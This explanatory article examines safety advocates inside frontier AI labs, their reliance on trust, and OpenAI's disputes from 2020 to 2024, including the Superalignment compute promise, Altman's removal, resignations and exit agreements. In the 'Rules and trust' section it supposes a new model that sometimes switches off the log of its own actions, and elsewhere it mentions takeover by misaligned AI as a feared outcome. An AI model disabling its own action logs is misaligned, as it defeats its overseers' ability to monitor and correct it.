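# Safety advocates inside AI labs: trust, reputation and their disputes with the wider safety community

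## Who argues for safety inside an AI lab, and why does trust matter to them?

Internal safety advocates are employees of frontier labs who press their employers to reduce the risks of the AI systems they build. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others). Some advocates have safety jobs, while others train models or build products and raise objections on their own initiative. They worry about misuse, such as a model helping someone plan a cyberattack, and about misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Some think that misalignment in a sufficiently capable system could end in human extinction. Day to day, advocates usually make more modest requests than that fear would suggest, such as a later launch, another round of tests, more computing power for safety research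 or a more candid public report.

Founders, executives and boards decide what an AI lab trains and when it releases it. Few safety advocates inside a lab have that authority, so most have to rely on persuasion. To persuade, they need confidential information, such as how an unreleased model behaved or which tests the launch team is considering skipping. Colleagues share this information with people they expect to keep it confidential, an arrangement that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has called a "trust equilibrium". The wider safety community outside the labs includes researchers, evaluators, campaigners, funders and writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them expect an insider who sees something alarming to say so in public or leave. An insider who meets either group's expectations tends to disappoint the other group.

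### The kinds of internal advocate

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. They have a good deal of say over which experiments they run, but they do not decide whether the team training the next model will use the results, and they often cannot decide whether to publish. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online magazine about AI, reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish and post online from about 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee told the magazine that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers who expected trouble at that stage wondered why they should start the project at all. This is one anonymous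 account from someone who left, but it is plausible. The effect would be hard to see from outside, because researchers would change what they study before anyone had refused them anything.

Other staff test models before release and write the safety reports that labs publish with them. They check for dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology, and for signs of misalignment. Their work is closest to the launch decision because the leading labs have safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But the testers only report their findings, and someone else acts on them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

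Policy staff deal with governments and draft their company's positions on regulation. Anthropic's public policy organisation covers model safety and transparency, among other areas. Policy staff can influence what their company asks of lawmakers, but because they speak for the company, they have little room to tell the same lawmakers that it is wrong.

Executives are the advocates with real power, when they choose to use it for safety, and Anthropic is the clearest case. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leadership took safety too lightly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes who controls it now. A company the co-founders jointly own holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a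 separate body whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock with voting rights "only on certain limited matters".

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If that is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal power that most employees elsewhere lack, but they seem to be able to use it only together with the founders. It would not help a worried researcher who disagrees with the founders.

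Capability researchers, who make models more powerful, have no safety duties and nobody asks for their opinion on safety, but some give it anyway. They are often the first to see a model behave oddly in training, and they have never been clearly separate from the safety staff. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led much of OpenAI's capability research before he left over disagreements that were partly about safety. Capability researchers can resign or, within limits, decline to work on a project, but otherwise they depend on persuasion like everyone else.

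### How many people work on safety

The best public estimate of safety staffing at the leading AI companies is a "rough estimate" by Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), published in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%.

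Labs vary widely around that average, and the public figures are not good enough to calculate a reliable share for each one. Mentat cites press reports that xAI's safety team has two or three people and OpenAI's has about 200. If Olson used the same figures, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them. She has not published her method or her definition of a safety role. The definition matters because alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, moderating abuse and drafting policy are different jobs. The total is also dated. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026. In March, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount within the year. Unless safety hiring has kept up, 3.4% is now too high.

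Older counts show how much the share of staff working on safety depends on who is counted. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the company had about 100 people working on capabilities research, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. That puts alignment at about a fifth of the total, far above 3.4%, but the total leaves out everyone who was not a researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and that only about 16 remained by August. That figure is hard to reconcile with 200 in 2026. OpenAI may have hired heavily in between, but the larger number probably also includes jobs that Kokotajlo would not have counted.

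Headcounts also don't measure the resources safety staff have. Access to the most advanced models varies within companies, and some employees report having little more of it than academics do, according to Transformer. Research on large models also takes computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a breakdown of how it allocates compute. Safety work accounted for about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems accounted for about 12%. The 6% is the company's own estimate for a single week, based on its own definition of safety work. It is still the nearest thing to a first-hand figure, and it does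 not suggest that headcounts are missing a large safety effort.

AI labs are becoming more commercial. The research group Epoch AI analysed their job advertisements and found that sales and related roles grew in about a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, finds that safety's share of Anthropic's publications has also been falling, and traces the company's reputation for safety mostly to its output in 2023. I would not rely on this count because, as its author concedes, it weights a short post and a major paper equally.

 

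Whatever the exact share, safety staff are a small minority among colleagues who have launch deadlines to meet. They can't prevail by outnumbering those colleagues, so their influence depends heavily on whether those colleagues want them included in discussions.

### The wider safety community and its ties to the labs

The outsiders who care most about AI safety are often the insiders' former colleagues, housemates or spouses. The field developed mostly outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many prominent researchers credit his writing with drawing them into the field. Most academics considered it fringe until quite recently, so its adherents built their own institutions, which Transformer describes. They include non-profit research groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, a training programme called MATS that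 is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and LessWrong, a forum where researchers publish without peer review.

Much of the money for this comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence where their money and effort will help most. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), perhaps the best known of these donors, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also the magazine's main funder. Some of the donors' money has gone to labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky had shared a group house with Dario Amodei and Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president and Karnofsky's wife. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was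 a friend of Daniela's who spent time at the house and had tried to recruit Dario, according to a Wall Street Journal account republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

The organisations that check the labs' work belong to the same circle. METR is a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests labs' models or investigates their incidents. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though the labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

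The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that their peers handled this tension in good faith, and it doesn't prove that anyone has gone easy on a friend. But it does explain why reputation matters so much. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told the magazine that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Trust saves people the work of checking. In a field this small, someone known for breaking confidences or making excuses for an employer will probably carry that reputation from one job to the next.

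Despite close ties, people in AI safety disagree about both the risks and the community's mistakes. Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Their most common account of how disaster might come was a takeover by misaligned AI, which seven accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected. When asked about the community's mistakes, some named its support for the leading labs, which they thought had fed a race, while others named its calls for a pause in AI development. Its insularity was also mentioned. McLean does not present the sample as representative, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute took part, so the true range of opinion is probably wider. Relations with the labs have since worsened. Nolan reports that Anthropic long counted the community among its closest allies, but that some prominent figures openly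 broke with it before the company's stock market listing in November 2026. One of them, Steven Adler, is a former OpenAI safety researcher.

### What "safety culture" means

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to name what the reactor's design and the operators' errors did not fully explain. In 1991 the group defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which gives safety the attention it deserves, ahead of everything else. Its revised account of the accident, published in 1992, includes an example. Inserting the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could, in some conditions, briefly raise its power instead of cutting it. Engineers had noticed this at a plant in Lithuania in 1983.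 The designers told other plants, but nobody properly covered the problem in the operating instructions, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

A lab's safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight it gives to safety in daily work. The concept fits AI labs less well than nuclear plants, where people agree on what a meltdown is and live near the reactor. Employees of an AI lab disagree about whether the worst dangers are real, and those dangers lie in the future and would fall mostly on other people. Drills and checklists, which keep people cautious in older industries, are also harder to write for a failure that nobody has yet seen.

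### Rules and trust

Two labs could care equally about safety but organise their safety work quite differently. Suppose an alignment researcher hears from an engineer over lunch, a week before a launch, that the new model sometimes switches off the log of its actions.

In a lab that relies on formal rules, it doesn't matter much whether people like an employee who has a safety concern about a launch. Written rules require her to report it and require a named officer, who can stop the launch, to answer her within a fixed time. If her manager punishes her for the report, she can invoke a formal procedure and perhaps call a regulator.

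In a trust-based safety culture, safety staff get access and a hearing because colleagues trust them. They have few fixed rights or procedures to rely on. Suppose a safety researcher messages the head of the launch team, whom she has known for three years, about a problem. He sends her the test transcripts that evening because she has never embarrassed him and was right the last time. They talk it over, and he gives her two days to look for the cause, though no document obliges him to do any of this.

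The informal version has the advantage that the engineer mentioned the flaw at all. If every such remark set off a formal report with the engineer's name on it, some engineers would keep quiet. Rules also cover only what their drafters foresaw, and in a company that does not care about safety they become box-ticking. The weakness of trust appears when the head of the launch team says no. The researcher can then go to his superior, let the matter drop, resign, or tell someone outside. Telling someone outside may protect the public this time, but it may also mean that nobody tells her about the next flaw.

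Written terms can settle in advance some questions about what can be disclosed, even where confidentiality is strict. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026, Anthropic kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. An employee who relies on goodwill usually has no such clause. Her colleagues may lose confidence in her even if she says only, "I saw something that worried me, and I cannot say what." Anthropic now plans to embed outside evaluators from several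 organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. This would give some outsiders a view similar to hers, on firmer terms.

Most labs mix the two arrangements. A safety framework is a set of rules, but the people who apply it still need someone to tell them what is going on. The informal part gets harder to keep up as a company grows. Anthropic began as a small group drawn largely from the safety community, and former employees told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to 5,000 staff. At that size, the researcher in the example has probably never met the head of the launch team.

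## How did disagreement over safety divide OpenAI between 2020 and 2024?

OpenAI lost two groups of safety advocates in four years. The first left in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic. The second left in 2024, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. In both episodes the participants disagreed about caution and commerce, which is how the disputes are often described, but they also argued about whether Altman told them the truth and who should run the company. People who agreed about safety sometimes disagreed about these other questions.

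Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival lab xAI. Several former directors and executives testified under penalty of perjury, before or during the trial in spring 2026. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late and so never weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. No court has found that the witnesses' accounts are true.

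### The split that produced Anthropic

OpenAI's founders believed in 2015 that a nonprofit was the most trustworthy owner for very powerful AI. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reports that this changed as the company reorganised to raise tens of billions of dollars. Altman came to think that the safest course was to give many people access to AI early, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws. This view also suited OpenAI commercially, because it had products to sell.

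Dario Amodei, then vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and several colleagues followed. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the disagreement was about how to commercialize AI carefully and honestly, and that he saw little use in continuing to fight someone else's vision from within. He denied that the group left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling AI, and pointed out that he had helped build GPT-3, the first model OpenAI sold. His explanation was narrower than the usual one, which is that OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly.

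Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, described a contest for control as well. In a memo he wrote for the board in 2023, he said that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Greg Brockman, another co-founder, fired. Sutskever testified under oath about the memo in October 2025. He said that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions but thought them unfair, and that he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Sutskever was on the other side of that contest, so his opinion of what was fair should not count for much. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who thinks a lab's leaders are careless has a good reason to want control of its research.

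Safety work continued at OpenAI after the departures, and some people joined afterwards because they thought they could influence it. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, believed in 2022 that OpenAI and other labs planned to study the long-term risks and promise in advance how they would react if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Under this plan, legislators could then use those promises as a template. Until they did, the plan relied on companies keeping promises that nobody could enforce.

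### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI made its best-known commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team under Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said that, over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to the problem. Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

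*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. The team got a much smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

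It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its word, because it never made clear what it was promising. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes another passage of the announcement, which sets four years as the deadline for solving the problem but gives no timetable for the 20%. The promise also covered only chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have taken a shrinking share of the company's chips as it bought more.

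On the loosest reading of its promise, OpenAI could give the team very little computing power in the first year without breaking it. But the company closed the team after ten months, so the team would never have received any computing power planned for later years. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but their account agrees with what Leike later wrote under his own name. The team published a paper in December 2023 about using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, a shortage of computing power stopped it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

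### Why the board removed Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed Brockman as chairman. The four directors behind the decision were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They gave the public no examples, and others soon offered theories. Fortune (2023) described a dispute between Sutskever and Altman over how quickly to sell AI products and how to limit the harm they might do. Reuters reported a possible link to a secret project on AI that could reason. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, recalls that "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase among people who follow AI.

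The sworn testimony fits the board's own explanation better than either theory. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until the board's majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and also accused him of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

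The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the other people involved. He said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati later gave some first-hand evidence herself, testifying that Altman told different people opposite things, at times deceived her and others, and undermined her in her job (Bensinger and Babu, 2026).

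One of Murati's complaints was directly about safety. She testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. This seems to be the episode in Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November. Asked about it in 2025, Sutskever said he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the trial, Musk's lawyers asserted that Altman had released the model without a review. Assuming this was true, an expert on nonprofit governance told them that no board could accept such conduct. Murati's testimony, if accurate, shows that Altman misled her about a safety check, but neither her testimony nor the expert's answer establishes whether anyone skipped the check.

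McCauley's testimony best shows how the directors connected candour with safety. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a structure that was supposed to resist pressure from investors. That structure could work only if executives kept the directors informed. By late 2023 she and others had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They worried that other people at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty when the stakes for safety were about to rise. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists further complaints, including that Altman had not told the board before launching ChatGPT to the public and had not properly disclosed possible conflicts of interest. On this view, the directors did not need to catch Altman releasing a dangerous model, because they could not have known whether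 he was about to release one.

In October 2023 Toner, an OpenAI director, co-wrote an article on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company and compared it unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman reproached her for it. According to the report on McCauley's testimony, he then misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever, the most senior safety advocate in the company, thought that publishing the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. Although the article was about safety, he and Toner disagreed over how far someone with responsibilities inside the company may criticise it in public.

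Altman denies the central charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he told the court there had been "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had handled his removal and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated his dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also said that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* describes the review as exonerating him, which goes further than the summary does.

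Altman's critics and OpenAI's summary both treat trust as the central issue, and neither supports the theory that the board acted because of a frightening discovery. They disagree about whether distrust of a chief executive can be separated from safety. Sutskever thought it could not. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes him as telling the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. Sutskever is hardly neutral about Altman and now runs a competing lab, but he also testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had little financial reason to harm the company.

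### Why the staff sided with Altman

By 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he deeply regretted his part in the affair. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

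At least some of the employees who signed the letter distrusted Altman, so it was not simply a vote of confidence in him or a vote against the safety advocates. The Decoder saw the staff's support as a sign that there were no widespread problems with his leadership. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she was afraid her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati, the source of much of the case against Altman, also wanted him to stay. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and pressed the directors to explain themselves more fully. Many employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a high price.

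The crisis also led to open disagreement about OpenAI's purpose. Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but not these. Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, led by people who had left OpenAI in 2020, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalls that his fellow directors were more supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

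The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which internal safety advocates usually lack, but they lost because they could not make the staff work for anyone else. Sutskever later said the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced. The directors might have kept some of the staff on their side by presenting evidence on the first day, though Murati already knew much of it and still wanted Altman back.

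### What the crisis did to safety staff

Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the new directors as more business-minded. Campbell testified that they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. Kokotajlo, who was still at OpenAI then, said the change in the board "sort of sealed the deal". He told Goldman that people who thought mainly about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were "increasingly marginalized" afterwards, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be consolidating power. He conceded that he could not see what was happening behind the scenes.

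After the November vote, Sutskever remained an employee but never returned to work. Despite reports that he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely, he had no access to its research and played no part in directing it. Kahn's sources said he had been the only team member with enough political capital to win arguments over its computing power. Five of them said the team's computing shortage grew worse after November. Another said the shortage had troubled the team from the start and had nothing to do with Sutskever's vote. Both accounts could be true, since the shortage could have begun earlier and worsened without him there to argue for the team.

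Kahn does not report anyone saying that managers cut the team's resources as a punishment. The team could have lost resources without any such intent, because it had a public promise but no agreed way to measure it and nobody to appeal to. In practice, its access to chips depended on how the leadership regarded Sutskever, who had just tried to remove the chief executive. This also affected safety staff who had played no part in that attempt, and some who had signed the letter to bring Altman back.

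### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike followed within hours, with a post that began "I resigned". They had led the same team but gave very different reasons for leaving.

Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed Altman, Brockman and Murati by name. Under oath the following year, he said he left because he had a "big new vision" that better suited a new company, Safe Superintelligence. He also testified at the trial that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important long-term work, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His distrust of Altman probably contributed to his leaving, but he has not said that he resigned over safety, so counting him among the safety resignations is an inference.

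Of the disputes at OpenAI in these years, Leike's was the most clearly about safety. On 17 May he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that the dispute had reached "a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He added that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted the company to devote far more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security, monitoring and the effects on society among the neglected subjects. He did not accuse Altman of lying to him.

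Altman and Brockman replied the next day. They thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to improve as each new model raised the stakes. They also said they did not yet know when future models would meet their safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. Their approach was to test the models they were building very thoroughly and learn from the results, with less emphasis on theoretical methods for controlling systems that did not yet exist. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought at the time that AGI was decades away, and anyone who agreed with them could see this approach as a sensible correction. Leike expected AGI much sooner and thought OpenAI was not on course to be ready for it.

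The company's conduct that month gave some support to Leike's criticism. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) cites people familiar with the launch of GPT-4o who said that staff had only nine days to test its safety. If they are right, OpenAI was skimping on the kind of testing that Altman and Brockman put at the centre of their approach.

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work. The company also created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman to advise the board. Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had recently joined OpenAI's board, became its chair.

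### The departures continue

According to The Decoder, at least seven people working on AGI safety left OpenAI between the board crisis and mid-May. OpenAI had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Kokotajlo had quit in April because he no longer trusted the leadership to handle AGI responsibly. An unnamed insider described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". Exit agreements discouraged people from criticising the company, so a polite farewell in this period is poor evidence that someone was content when they left.

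More left over the summer. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up", Kokotajlo told Goldman. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial. Others at OpenAI still worked on the safety of its current models, and some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to groups where they could continue similar research.

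Those who stayed had fewer senior allies. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and business, reports that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job as head of Preparedness, the team that tracks catastrophic risks from the company's models. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had been the only person left in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Schulman followed Leike to Anthropic in August, so some of the second group of safety advocates ended up at the company the first group had founded. Murati left in September. She often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the commercial team, although she had also taken part in refusing chips to Superalignment. Lilian Weng, the head of safety, left in November. By April 2025, only two of the five staff members who had joined Altman on the original Safety and Security Committee were still in the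 same or similar jobs.

Miles Brundage's resignation in October 2024 was the least hostile of the prominent departures. He had been at OpenAI for more than six years and led its AGI Readiness team, which studied how the company and society could prepare for AGI. He wrote that the company increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, and that people often dismissed warnings from industry as hype. He thought he would have more influence outside. OpenAI had also narrowed his job over the years as it brought in senior policy staff with political experience, and his economics group was about to move to the new chief economist. Meyer suggests that these changes may have contributed to his decision, though Brundage did not mention them as a reason.

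Brundage also complained about corner-cutting on safety, but he was writing about AI companies in general. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI, and he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He blamed incentives more than individuals, arguing that a company's interests differ from society's and that no lab can easily prove to its competitors that it is being careful. His explanation differed from McCauley's because replacing an untrustworthy chief executive would not change those incentives.

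When he left, OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team and distributed its members among other groups. Campbell, who was on the team, testified that she could not find another job at OpenAI doing the work she cared about, and that about half the team left. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work. Under cross-examination, she accepted that OpenAI needed vast computing power to develop commercial products, but said it did not necessarily need it for the mission. She also said that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

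OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models, and a spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from his independent work. He had not decided whether to accept, and wrote that doing so might compromise his independence, or at least make other people doubt it.

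## Would a right to warn the public destroy the trust that safety staff depend on?

When Miles Brundage published his criticisms in October 2024, OpenAI had already promised that former employees would keep their shares whatever they said about the company. It made that promise only in May, after a departing employee refused to sign its exit agreement and the terms became public. In June, thirteen current and former lab employees proposed a "right to warn", the freedom to tell outsiders about risks without retaliation. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who also cared about those risks, thought the proposal would ruin the informal trust that gives safety staff their access.

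### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) after a set period of work. It asked departing employees to sign a release promising not to disparage the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose equity that had already vested. Kelsey Piper of Vox disclosed the arrangement on 17 May 2024. She wrote, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that the agreement forbade former employees "for the rest of their lives" from criticising OpenAI. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

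The clause was somewhat narrower than Piper's description. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, quotes it as covering disparaging or derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, signed the release and assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, as she explains in a comment in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024). But few people would want to test that in court with their savings at stake. Because those who signed could not mention the agreement, people who joined OpenAI later had little chance of learning what they would have to agree to when they left.

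The employee who refused to sign was Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI, mostly on forecasting. He understood from the paperwork and his correspondence with the company that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI later mattered more. In comments under a LessWrong post by simeon_c, he valued the equity at roughly 85% of his family's net worth and said he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites press estimates of $1.7 million to $2 million in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Refusing to sign left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets, because he was bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

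OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's article. The next day Altman posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision and "did not know this was happening". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents his post alongside Vox's findings. Vox then published documents Altman had signed in April 2023, which set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it sweeping power over former employees' shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had also signed such documents. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, so his signature does not prove that his denial was false, but it does make his ignorance harder to excuse.

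On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", NBC Los Angeles reported. According to Quartz, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and said it would release former staff from it unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees. Anthropic, which had similar terms in its standard severance agreements, began to remove them in June and said it would not enforce the old ones.

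OpenAI's retreat was less consistent than its announcement suggested. Some former employees received an email releasing them from the clause, while others learned only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that his release did not allow him to say that the clause had existed, so he asked the company for permission before mentioning it in public. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, yet *Non-Disparagement Canaries* found only seven who had publicly said they were free of the terms. Piper thought that OpenAI had released nearly everyone and that most of them had not announced it. According to her, the exception for mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders, so the restriction may have lasted longest for the most senior former employees.

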